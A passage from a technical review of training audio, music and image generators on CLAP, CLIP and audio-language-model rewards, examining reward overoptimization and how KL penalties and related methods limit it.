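A generator could perhaps raise its CLAP score with a voice that says "a dog is barking" instead of the sound of a dog. CLAP's training makes this less likely than it is for written prompt words to appear in pictures optimized for CLIP. *ReCLAP* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that the captions used to train CLAP describe the sound events and the scene, not the spoken content. A recording of someone talking about a dog would probably have a caption such as "a man speaks", so training would do little to connect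 the spoken word "dog" with the written one.

Tests of speech recognition support this. *GLAP* (Dinkel, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several CLAP models could match the transcript of a spoken sentence to its recording. The models ranked the right recording first at most 0.1% of the time. In a second test, the models had to identify which of 30 words a person had spoken. LAION-CLAP, a widely used version, was right 3.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for random guessing.

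These results make it unlikely, but not impossible, that a generator could raise its score from an ordinary CLAP model by speaking the words of the prompt. The tests measure whether the correct words score higher than many alternatives, but an optimizer can exploit even a small increase in one score. Dinkel and colleagues also did not test whether a voice naming a sound event raises the similarity to a prompt for that event.

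The risk is greater for models that have learned to match speech with its transcript. Dinkel and colleagues trained one such model, GLAP, on sounds, music and a very large amount of transcribed speech. It found the right recording for an English transcript 93.8% of the time and identified 96.6% of the spoken words in the 30-word test. Only the phrasing of a text indicates to GLAP whether it refers to spoken words or to a sound, so "dog" stands for the spoken word and "The sound of dog can be heard" for the animal. If a developer used GLAP as a reward with short prompts such as "dog barking", a voice reading the prompt might score very well. This is an inference from GLAP's training and prompts, which Dinkel and colleagues did not test.

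Audio-language models, which answer questions about audio clips in text, can be misled by spoken claims about the sounds in a clip. In *One Waveform, Two Stories*, Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) combined recordings of environmental sounds with a synthesized voice that made a true or false claim about them, then asked five such models which environmental sound was present. Accuracy was 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points lower when the claim was false than when it was true. This range overstates the harm from false claims alone, because a true claim gives the model the answer. The models still made errors about the order of two sounds when the voice spoke only after both had finished, so the voice drowning out the sounds can't fully explain the errors. Telling the models to rely on the environmental sounds helped in some cases and made others worse.

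A developer who replaces CLAP with an audio-language model to score clips more accurately could therefore increase the reward a generator gets for including spoken words from the prompt. Recordings like those of Wang and colleagues could also show whether such words raise CLAP scores. A researcher could mix the same background sound with the same voice saying either "a dog is barking" or "a siren is passing", and use CLAP to score both clips against the prompt "a dog barks". If the first clip consistently scored higher across many sounds and voices, the spoken words would be the likely cause.

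## Training audio and music generators on CLAP similarity

Training on CLAP similarity has mostly helped audio generators so far. Of four studies that used CLAP as the only reward, three found improvements on other measures too, while the fourth found that two other measures got worse.

To detect overoptimization, a study has to track a measure that the training did not reward, because a higher CLAP score can't reveal it. The study should preferably take this measure at several points during training, since a generator that improved and then declined may still end up better than it began.

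### TangoFlux's training loop

TangoFlux is a flow model that turns a text prompt into up to 30 seconds of sound. Its developers first trained it in the ordinary way on about 445,000 captioned sounds. They then tuned it with a method they call CLAP-ranked preference optimization. Each round works like this:

1. A program draws 20,000 prompts at random from the 45,000 captions in AudioCaps' training set.
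2. The current generator makes five clips for each prompt, or 100,000 in total.
3. CLAP scores each clip against its prompt. The highest-scoring of the five becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring becomes the loser.
4. The generator trains on the 20,000 pairs for eight passes with a version of DPO, and the result makes the clips for the next round.

The developers stopped after five rounds because performance had levelled off. Picking the best of five applies only 0.81 nats of optimization pressure, but the pressure accumulates because each round starts from the generator the previous round produced.

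*TangoFlux* reports results on 886 test captions and separately on those that describe several sound events.

| Measure | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Several events, before | Several events, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP similarity | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.488 |
| Label divergence (lower is better) | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 80.2 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.2 |

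The label divergence is the KL divergence between the label probabilities a sound classifier assigns to a generated clip and those it assigns to a real recording with the same caption. It is not the same as the KL divergence from the reference model. The Fréchet distance compares the statistics of generated and real sounds, as FID does for images. Both measures improved, although neither was part of the reward.

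The CLAP similarities in the table come from a different checkpoint than the one used to rank the clips, which protects against exploits that work on only one set of weights. However, both are LAION-CLAP checkpoints and, judging by their names, were trained on the same data, so they probably share weaknesses such as insensitivity to the order of events.

CLAP similarity rose as much on prompts with several events as on all prompts, but label divergence fell less than half as much on the former. Part of the CLAP gain on the multi-event prompts may therefore not reflect a real improvement, though the differences are small and reported without error margins. None of the three measures would reliably show whether the generator had started to play events at the same time when they should follow each other.

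In a listening test with 50 new prompts, at least four people rated each clip from TangoFlux and three other generators. TangoFlux had an average rank of 1.1 for relevance to the prompt and 1.7 for sound quality. The test did not include the version of TangoFlux from before the CLAP training, so it can't show how much of this success came from that training.

The developers also tested CLAP as a judge by using it for best-of-N selection on the finished generator. Selecting the best of 15 samples instead of taking a single sample raised the CLAP similarity from 0.480 to 0.502 and lowered the label divergence from 1.15 to 1.11, while the Fréchet distance stayed at about 75. These results show no sign of verifier hacking at this selection strength, about 1.8 nats.

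Finally, they compared CLAP's pairs with two existing sets of preference data, training the untuned generator for one round on each.

| Source of the preferences | CLAP similarity | Label divergence | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATON, human labels | 0.437 | 1.20 | 80.5 |
| Audio-Alpaca, automatic labels | 0.448 | 1.20 | 80.0 |
| CLAP-ranked pairs | 0.453 | 1.18 | 79.1 |

CLAP's pairs did best on all three measures, but this doesn't show that CLAP judges sounds better than people do. According to *DRAGON*, BATON has only 2,763 clips and Audio-Alpaca 15,000, so the amount of data may explain the result. CLAP's pairs also came from TangoFlux itself, which made them more relevant to its errors.

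### How the DPO loss can fall while both errors rise

A flow model's squared error in predicting the velocity for a clip indicates how well it models that clip. Let e_w be the error on the winner, e_l the error on the loser, and e_w,ref and e_l,ref the reference model's errors on the same two clips. The DPO loss for flow models is then

loss = −ln σ( β[ (e_l − e_l,ref) − (e_w − e_w,ref) ] )

The loss depends only on the difference between the change in error on the winner and the change in error on the loser. It therefore falls if both errors grow but the loser's grows faster, even though the generator now models the winner worse than before.

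To counter this, TangoFlux adds the ordinary training loss on the winner:

total loss = DPO loss + e_w

In a toy example with β = 5, the reference model has an error of 1.0 on both clips.

| Generator | e_w | e_l | DPO loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| Both errors rise | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.23 |
| Only the loser's error rises | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

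The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows, so it does not train the generator to keep modelling the winner well. But the total loss is lower when the winner's error stays at 1.0.

The extra term slowed the problem but did not end it. When the developers trained on fixed pairs from the untuned generator, both errors rose in every round with either loss. The errors rose steadily with the extra term, but much faster after the third round with DPO alone. The extra term also let the generator reach higher CLAP similarities at about the same label divergence and Fréchet distance. The benchmark results improved while the errors were rising, so a rising error on the winners doesn't by itself mean that the generator is getting worse.

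The extra term also can't correct CLAP's mistakes. If CLAP overrates the winning clip, the ordinary training loss makes the generator better at producing clips like it.

### Fresh pairs and fixed pairs

The most informative experiment in *TangoFlux* compares a generator that made new clips before each of the five rounds with one that trained on the same pairs in every round.

With fixed pairs, CLAP similarity peaked in the second round and then fell, while the label divergence rose. After five rounds, both were worse than after the first. With fresh pairs, CLAP similarity rose until the fourth round and the label divergence kept falling.

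The developers suspect that the decline with fixed pairs is overoptimization. They suggest that the reference model normally limits how far DPO moves the generator, but that updating it every round while reusing the same data may weaken this limit, since each round then keeps the generator close only to its version from the previous round.

However, an exploited reward normally keeps rising, and here the CLAP similarity fell too. That similarity was measured with the evaluation checkpoint, so the score from the ranking checkpoint could have kept rising. A simpler explanation is that the generator overfitted to 20,000 old pairs that resembled its current output less and less. If so, the problem was the stale data rather than CLAP.

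The run with fresh pairs is a better test of CLAP as a reward, because CLAP could score whatever the generator had learned to produce. The label divergence was measured after every round, so it could have shown the clips matching real recordings better at first and then worse. It only improved, which is fair evidence that five rounds were not too many by that measure.

### Reinforcement learning on CLAP alone

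In *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the finished TangoFlux model further. They first used language models to expand the short labels and captions of an internal sound collection into detailed descriptions, and trained TangoFlux on these. They then applied GRPO, using CLAP similarity, the label divergence and the Fréchet distance as rewards, both separately and together.

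| Generator | Fréchet distance | Label divergence | CLAP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 181.5 ± 5.7 | 2.142 ± 0.020 | 0.326 ± 0.025 |
| After training on detailed captions | 161.9 ± 5.5 | 1.028 ± 0.011 | 0.546 ± 0.034 |
| Then GRPO on CLAP similarity | 171.8 ± 5.5 | 1.060 ± 0.014 | 0.565 ± 0.033 |
| Then GRPO on Fréchet distance | 157.7 ± 5.3 | 1.090 ± 0.018 | 0.553 ± 0.027 |
| Then GRPO on label divergence | 167.5 ± 6.4 | 1.021 ± 0.018 | 0.559 ± 0.030 |
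| Then GRPO on all three | 158.8 ± 5.7 | 1.012 ± 0.019 | 0.567 ± 0.030 |

Training TangoFlux on detailed captions raised CLAP similarity by 0.220, ten times the gain from the later GRPO training on the combined reward. The better captions may not account for the whole gain, since this step also trained TangoFlux further on a new collection of sounds.

With CLAP as the only reward, CLAP similarity rose by 0.020, while the Fréchet distance grew by 6% and the label divergence by 3%. The harm is better established than the benefit, because the reported ranges for the label divergence don't overlap and those for the Fréchet distance barely do, while those for CLAP similarity overlap almost completely. Each of the other two rewards worsened one of the measures it did not target, while CLAP worsened both.

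This is the clearest warning sign from any generator trained on CLAP similarity, but Gu and colleagues report only the end of each run, so we can't tell whether the clips improved before they got worse. They also did not ask people to listen. Both measures that got worse compare the clips with real recordings, so a generator that learned to leave out background noise would score worse on them, though listeners might not mind.

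The combined reward avoided the damage and raised CLAP similarity by at least as much. But these results are not an independent check, because the reward included all three measures. Calculating the label divergence also requires a real recording to compare against for each prompt, whereas CLAP requires only the prompt.

### Music

CLAP similarity is a poor guide to which of two pieces of music people will prefer. The DRAGON paper reports 2,301 ratings by 63 people of 1,676 pieces, mostly made by music generators. The correlation between the ratings and CLAP similarity was 0.194. Among pieces for the same prompt, the rank correlation was only 0.135. If ratings and similarity both follow bell curves, the better-liked of two such pieces has the higher CLAP similarity about 55% of the time. The raters gave one overall grade for quality and match to the prompt, so CLAP similarity may measure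 that match better than these figures suggest.

Training on CLAP similarity still helped. DRAGON starts with a diffusion model that makes 32-second instrumental pieces. Before each training step, it generates two pieces for each of 40 prompts and uses CLAP to pick the better one. A loss related to DPO then moves the generator toward the higher-scoring pieces and away from the others. About a tenth of the time, the pieces come from the original generator instead of the current one, which helps keep the generator close to its starting point.

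The developers also scaled every ten-second excerpt to the same peak level before CLAP scored it, so that the generator couldn't raise its reward by changing the volume.

On 2,185 test prompts, tuning raised the generator's average CLAP similarity from 0.300 to 0.317, and the tuned generator scored higher than the original on 60.1% of the prompts. A model that predicts human ratings rated the tuned generator's piece higher on 68.7% of them. This predictor takes its input from a CLAP audio encoder, so it is not independent of the reward, and an exploit of that encoder could raise both scores.

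Other measures in *DRAGON* give a mixed picture.

| Measure | Before | After training on CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance to the training music, audio compressor's features | 7.47 | 6.22 |
| Fréchet distance to the training music, CLAP features | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Fréchet distance to a second music collection, CLAP features | 0.155 | 0.213 |
| Vendi score (higher is more diverse) | 12.2 | 9.5 |

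The generated music became more like real music by the measure in the first row, but less like it in CLAP's own embedding space. The first row uses features from the network that compresses audio for the generator, and that network has no connection to CLAP. The Vendi score, which estimates how many completely dissimilar pieces would be as varied as the generated set, fell by more than a fifth.

The modality gap could explain why the generated music moved away from real music in CLAP's space. The Fréchet distance between CLAP's embeddings of the training captions and of the music they describe was nearly 1, while the two music collections were only about 0.1 apart. Rewarding generated music for moving closer to a text embedding may therefore pull it out of the region where real music lies. Its distance to the training captions fell from 0.901 to 0.852, but its distance to two of three other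 sets of captions rose slightly. The loss of variety could also have increased the distance to real music.

Another of DRAGON's rewards compares the CLAP embeddings of a piece with the distribution of the training captions' embeddings, without checking the piece against its own prompt. Training on this reward raised the average CLAP similarity between pieces and their own prompts to 0.325, compared with 0.317 from training on that similarity directly. A generator can apparently gain CLAP similarity by making music that suits descriptions in general. The comparison rests on one training run for each reward, but it also shows that the run on CLAP similarity stopped well short of the highest score the generator could reach, so it was a mild test for overoptimization.

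The listening test covered two trained generators, but not the one trained on CLAP similarity. One was trained on the rating predictor, and the other was trained to bring each piece closer to real music, using the audio compressor's features. For each, 21 people compared 20 pairs of five-second excerpts, with one excerpt in each pair from the trained generator and the other from the original.

| Reward | Preferred by the rating predictor | Preferred by listeners |
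|---|---|---|
| Rating predictor | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| Closeness to real music | 78.3% | 61.0% |

Listeners preferred both tuned generators to the original, but by much smaller margins than the predictor estimated. The generator trained on the predictor no longer led when people judged the music, and the developers suspect some overfitting to the predictor. If the 68.7% for the CLAP-trained generator shrank in the same proportion as the 78.3% did, listeners would prefer it about 57% of the time. This is a rough guess, because the predictor may be more or less accurate for that generator.

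### Real soundtracks as the winners

A generator that adds sound to silent videos can learn from a similar contrastive score, which compares audio with video instead of text. *MultiSoundGen* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to rank clips and guide DPO, as TangoFlux uses CLAP, but makes two changes that affect what a generator can exploit.

The first change is that the winner in every pair is the video's real soundtrack, and the loser is the generated clip with the lowest score. If the scoring model wrongly rates a generated clip very highly, the error can keep that clip from being the loser but can't make it an example to imitate. Text-to-audio developers could do the same with captioned recordings, although Yang and colleagues argue that the approach suits video better because a video has one true soundtrack, while many different sounds can fit a caption.

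The second change is to the score. Their model compares each short segment of audio with the matching segment of video, and the reward is the average of the lowest quarter of these similarities, so good segments can't make up for bad ones. Suppose one clip has six segments with a similarity of 0.40 and two with 0.10, while another has eight segments with 0.30. The first clip has the higher ordinary average, 0.325 compared with 0.30, but its reward is 0.10 and the second clip's is 0.30.

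Scoring each segment separately could backfire with CLAP, because a text prompt describes the whole clip, while each segment of video shows what should be audible at that moment. If a developer scored every segment against "a dog barks, then a siren passes", segments with only a dog or only a siren would lower the reward, so training would favor playing both sounds throughout even more strongly.

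On 144 videos with several sound events, the tuned generator did slightly better than its starting model, MMAudio. A measure of timing errors fell from 0.379 to 0.360, and one version of the Fréchet distance fell from 4.10 to 3.72. The match between sound and video, measured with a separate embedding model called ImageBind, barely changed, from 0.342 to 0.343. On 356 videos with a single event, timing also improved a little, but the Fréchet distance worsened from 1.70 to 1.75. The reward did not use ImageBind, so the ImageBind score could have revealed a large mismatch between sound and picture. However, such small changes are a weak test, especially since Yang and colleagues froze most of the generator's layers to limit how much it could change.

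### An audio-language model as the reward

In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced CLAP with Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model. They trained a flow model with 470 million parameters on 3.7 million captioned sounds, then tuned it with Flow-GRPO for 1,000 steps. The generator made 24 clips for each prompt, and Qwen2.5-Omni had to answer yes or no when asked whether each clip contained the sound events the prompt described.

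The reward is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers:

R = p(yes) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Because the reward uses probabilities instead of the answer itself, it can rank clips that would all get a "yes". The model produces only one token per clip, which keeps the compute low.

Li and colleagues chose this reward because CLAP is weak at capturing the order of events and the relationships between them. Qwen2.5-Omni's scores had a rank correlation of 0.589 with one collection of human ratings, compared with 0.477 for LAION-CLAP's. To make reward hacking easier to notice, they evaluated the generator with a different model, Qwen3-Omni, and with Microsoft's version of CLAP. A third model, AudioBox-Aesthetics, rated sound quality.

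They also trained a version with CLAP similarity as the reward. The tests used 1,500 prompts, many with several events in a particular order.

| Training | Qwen3-Omni score | CLAP similarity | Production quality | Content usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.923 | 5.238 |
| CLAP reward | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.063 | 5.276 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni reward | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.064 | 5.328 |

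The CLAP reward improved every measure, including three unrelated to CLAP, and achieved 70% of the gain in Qwen3-Omni score that the more elaborate Qwen2.5-Omni reward did. Each reward did better than the other on the measure most similar to it. Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni come from the same family and may miss the same flaws, so the gap in Qwen3-Omni score (0.711 versus 0.737) probably overstates the advantage of the audio-language model. Its better score for content usefulness is more independent evidence in its favor, but the difference is small.

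These results seem to conflict with those of Gu and colleagues, whose generator got worse on two measures when they trained it with GRPO on CLAP similarity alone. The studies used different generators and training settings, and CLAP similarity is the only measure they share. Li and colleagues did not compare their clips with real recordings, and Gu and colleagues did not use a quality model or an audio-language model. The audio from both generators may have become cleaner and more obviously on topic but less like real recordings.

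Li and colleagues' listening test is the only one of these that compares the same text-to-audio generator before and after tuning. Ten audio experts rated ten clips from each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Overall quality | Relevance to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Resonate before tuning | 3.44 | 3.37 |
| Resonate after tuning | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| TangoFlux | 3.51 | 3.66 |

Both ratings rose by more than 0.4 points, so listeners heard an improvement alongside the increase in reward. With only ten clips per system, a few unusually good or bad ones could noticeably change the averages. The test did not include the version trained on CLAP similarity, so no listening test has yet compared a CLAP reward with an audio-language model reward on this generator.

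The new reward also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that adding too much noise during sampling lowered the Qwen3-Omni score slightly, from 0.737 to 0.732, and warn that it can easily lead to reward hacking. They also ask the model only whether the clip contains the described events, so it could answer "yes" when the dog and the siren sound at the same time, even though the prompt described one after the other.

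## KL penalties and other ties to the original model

A developer who can't remove the flaws from a similarity score can still limit how far the generator moves from the original model during training, usually by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. The penalty works well against exploits that the original model would almost never produce, but it also discourages good outputs that are equally rare.

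### The optimum of the penalized objective

For one prompt, let π(x) be the probability that the tuned generator produces output x, π_ref(x) the same probability for the reference model, and r(x) the score. Training maximizes

J(π) = E_{x∼π}[ r(x) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. This is the objective behind the DPO loss, and its optimum is the same distribution:

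p*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If we solve this for the reward, as DPO does, and put the result into J, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals p*. The best generator under this objective is the original one with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

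Comparing two outputs removes Z, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, point out:

p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂) × exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β )

In a toy example, an exploit has a reference probability of 0.001 and a CLIP similarity of 0.60. Faithful outputs have the remaining 0.999 probability and a similarity of 0.35. With β = 0.05, the odds of the exploit are (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.25/0.05), or about 0.149, so its probability rises to 13%.

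| β | Exploit's share | Average score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.353 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 13% | 0.382 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.599 | 6.86 |

The exploit appears in half of all outputs when β is about 0.036, so a fairly small change in β can turn it from a minor problem into one that affects most outputs. A developer who looked only at the average score would prefer the last row.

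The formula contains only an output's reference probability and its score, so the penalty discourages rare good outputs as much as rare exploits. If the rare output were an excellent picture that CLIP rightly scored 0.60, its share would be the same in every row.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the cosine by 2.5, as CLIPScore does, weakens the same β by a factor of 2.5. GRPO can weaken it far more, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If the cosines in a group have a standard deviation of 0.01, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.0004 on the cosine scale. An exploit in the group raises the standard deviation, which strengthens the penalty. But with one exploit among 24 samples in the toy example, the β of 0.04 acts like only about 0.002, far below 0.036.

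### How training computes the divergence

The KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished images is out of reach, because it would require adding up every sampling path that leads to each image. *DPOK* (2023), an early method for training diffusion models with policy gradients, uses an upper bound instead. A finished image is only the last point on its path, so two generators cannot differ more in their images than in their whole paths. The divergence between paths is a sum over steps:

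KL(π(x₀) ‖ π_ref(x₀)) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL( π(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ π_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) ]

Each term is easy to compute:

1. The current generator and the reference model receive the same prompt and the same noisy picture x_t.
2. Each predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner picture. The sampler adds the same amount of random noise in both cases.
3. The divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their averages, divided by twice the variance.
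4. The program adds up the results for all steps and multiplies the sum by β.

*DPOK* gives separate weights to the reward and the sum of the KL divergences at each step, out of concern that a generator trained only on a reward would lose too much of its original skill. *DLPO* (2024) tests this objective on the text-to-speech model WaveGrad2 and compares it with a variant that puts the KL penalty inside the reward. The basic objective has hardly changed since then. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) still defines it as the final reward minus β times the sum of the divergences at each step.

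For flow models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, derive the penalty from the difference between the velocities that the two models predict:

KL_t = (Δt/2) × ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )² × ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

Here Δt is the length of the step and σ_t is the amount of noise the sampler adds at time t, where t = 0 is the finished image. They set σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), which makes the squared bracket equal to (a/2 + 1/a)² × (1 − t)/t. The penalty for the same difference in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The early steps, when t is near 1, mostly determine content and layout, so the penalty should restrain changes to fine texture more than changes to what the picture shows. It would then help more against adversarial textures than against an unwanted second dog, although this is an inference from the formula.

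The computed KL divergence also depends on the noise setting a. Lowering a from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies the divergence by about 32 for the same two networks, so KL values from different samplers are not comparable.

At most, GRPO's clipping limits how far a single update can go. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if every batch is sampled from the current weights, the clipped ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect, so only the KL penalty remains.

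### Training with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. GenEval uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, and the text reward measures how accurately a picture spells the requested words. The third reward, PickScore, is built on CLIP, so it is the closest to plain CLIP similarity, which they did not use as a reward. They then measured picture quality on a separate set of prompts.

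| Reward | KL penalty | Reward before | Reward after | Aesthetic score | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
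| PickScore | No | 21.72 | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With GenEval and text accuracy, the penalty barely lowered the reward and prevented most of the damage to image quality. With PickScore, every quality measure improved even without a penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to PickScore's overlap with those measures. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results. Judging by the example pictures, the penalty prevented this, though Liu and colleagues give no figure for diversity. A developer who trained on CLIP similarity and checked only average quality could miss the same loss of variety.

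They tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training, so the table compares a well-chosen penalty with no penalty. They also report that the penalty required longer training and that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

He et al. trained the same generator for the same number of steps with β = 0 and β = 0.01, and measured diversity as the average difference between images generated from the same prompt. The reward included neither CLIPScore nor HPSv3, a recent model of human preference.

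| Reward | β | Reward after | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Text accuracy, 600 steps | 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 28.0 | 19.4 |
| Text accuracy, 600 steps | 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 28.6 | 21.3 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 28.5 | 15.9 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |

Again the penalty preserved quality and diversity, but here it clearly slowed the gains. The penalized runs may have had better quality partly because they had not optimized the reward as far. CLIPScore was a poor indicator of overoptimization. In the GenEval run without a penalty, it rose slightly, while HPSv3 fell by more than a quarter and so did diversity.

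The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. He and colleagues used prompts for one to nine objects to train the generator to draw the right number, then prompted it for ten or eleven.

| Training, 2,000 steps | Correct, trained task | Correct, 10 objects | Correct, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
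| β = 0 | 77% | 28% | 15% |

The original model almost never drew ten objects when asked to, so the penalty discouraged correct pictures just as it would discourage an exploit. It did a lot of harm at β = 0.04 and almost none at 0.01, at least for the counts outside the training range. He et al. don't report quality or diversity for this test, so it can't show which β was best overall.

### Prevention or delay

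Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking or only delays it. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, because their penalized runs eventually reached about the same reward with better pictures. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty mainly slowed training. At comparable rewards, pictures from their runs with and without it showed similar hacking.

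Liang and colleagues give no figures or values of β for this comparison, so the table from *Flow-GRPO* is stronger evidence. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on plain CLIP similarity, which rose from 0.225 to 0.343. But they report no other measure for that run and don't connect it to their remark about the penalty.

Both findings could be right for different rewards. p* has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of all distributions with the same average score, so at equal reward, a fully trained penalized generator should have moved less from that model than an unpenalized one. This helps only if faithful outputs can reach that reward. In the toy example, no faithful output scores above 0.35, so an average of 0.599 requires the exploit, with or without a penalty. The penalty can at most delay the exploit at β = 0.02, but at β = 0.1 it keeps the exploit at 1.2% however long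 training lasts.

GenEval gives full marks to a correct picture, so a generator can reach 0.95 without exploiting the metric. CLIP similarity isn't capped at the score of a true match, and optimized images can score well above real ones. The GenEval results may therefore overstate how much a KL penalty can help when the reward is CLIP or CLAP similarity.

### Penalizing only suspect samples

He and colleagues reason that an output needs a penalty only if its reward is wrong. Their method, GARDO, looks for such outputs with two other scorers, an aesthetic model and ImageReward, which play no part in the reward itself. For each batch:

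1. Every scorer ranks the pictures, and each picture gets a win rate, the share of the batch that it beats.
2. The program subtracts the average of a picture's win rates on the two other scorers from its win rate on the reward.
3. The KL penalty applies only to the pictures with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch.

Suppose one picture beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers. Its text-accuracy win rate exceeds the average of the other two by 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it probably receives the penalty. A picture with win rates of 95%, 90% and 80% has a difference of only 0.10 and probably avoids it. A rare good picture can therefore become more common without a penalty, provided that the other scorers also rate it highly. An exploit that raises all three scores would avoid the penalty too. This is a real risk with a CLIP reward, because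 similar encoders may share weaknesses.

GARDO also resets the reference model to the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. Resets speed up training, but they weaken the tie to the original. If training with an ordinary penalty reaches its optimum before each reset, every period multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k periods the result is

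π_ref(x) exp(k r(x)/β) / Z

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. With β = 0.1, the toy exploit has a share of 1.2% after the first period, 13% after the second and 99.6% after the fifth. TangoFlux's developers suspected a similar loss of restraint in their run with fixed pairs.

GARDO's third part guards against loss of variety. When a picture's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by the picture's distance from the most similar picture in its group, so training favors good pictures that differ from the rest.

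| Training on GenEval, 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity part, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same reward as the unpenalized run with far less damage, though its HPSv3 score still fell below the original model's 9.70. The diversity part of the method accounts for much of the improvement. GARDO also did well on the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but these results are weaker evidence because it used both to decide which pictures to penalize.

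Continuing the text-accuracy run from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.6 to 21.0. These declines are small but consistent with the resets slowly loosening the tie to the original model. On the counting task, GARDO matched the unpenalized run's 77% and drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the unpenalized run.

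### Ties to real data

A developer can avoid preserving the original model's faults by tying the generator to real data instead. The simplest way is to keep adding the ordinary training loss on real captioned images or sounds. TangoFlux adds this loss only on clips made by the generator, which can contain the generator's faults. Real recordings would not have those faults, and they would include sounds that the original generator rarely makes.

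For a generator with computable probabilities, the training loss is the average of −ln π(x) over real data. Minimizing it also minimizes KL(p_data ‖ π), where p_data is the distribution of real data. In the usual penalty π comes first, and the penalty is severe when the generator makes something that the reference model almost never makes. With π second, the loss is instead severe when the generator stops making something that occurs in the data.

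Suppose a toy exploit never occurs in real data and takes a share s of the generator's outputs, while the other outputs keep the distribution of the data. With the same scores as before, training maximizes

0.35 + 0.25s + β ln(1 − s)

The maximum is at s = 1 − β/0.25, where s is the exploit's share. That share is 60% at β = 0.1, 80% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.02, and it falls to zero only when β reaches 0.25. With the usual penalty, an output that the reference model could never produce would have a share of zero at any β.

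In this toy example, the tie to real data preserves some normal outputs but is much worse than the KL penalty at preventing exploits. The actual shares of normal outputs and exploits would differ, because the losses of diffusion models are related to −ln π(x) but not equal to it, and training usually stops before the optimum. A developer could use both, the tie to real data to keep real content available and the KL penalty to discourage unfamiliar outputs.

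### Constraints on optimization during sampling

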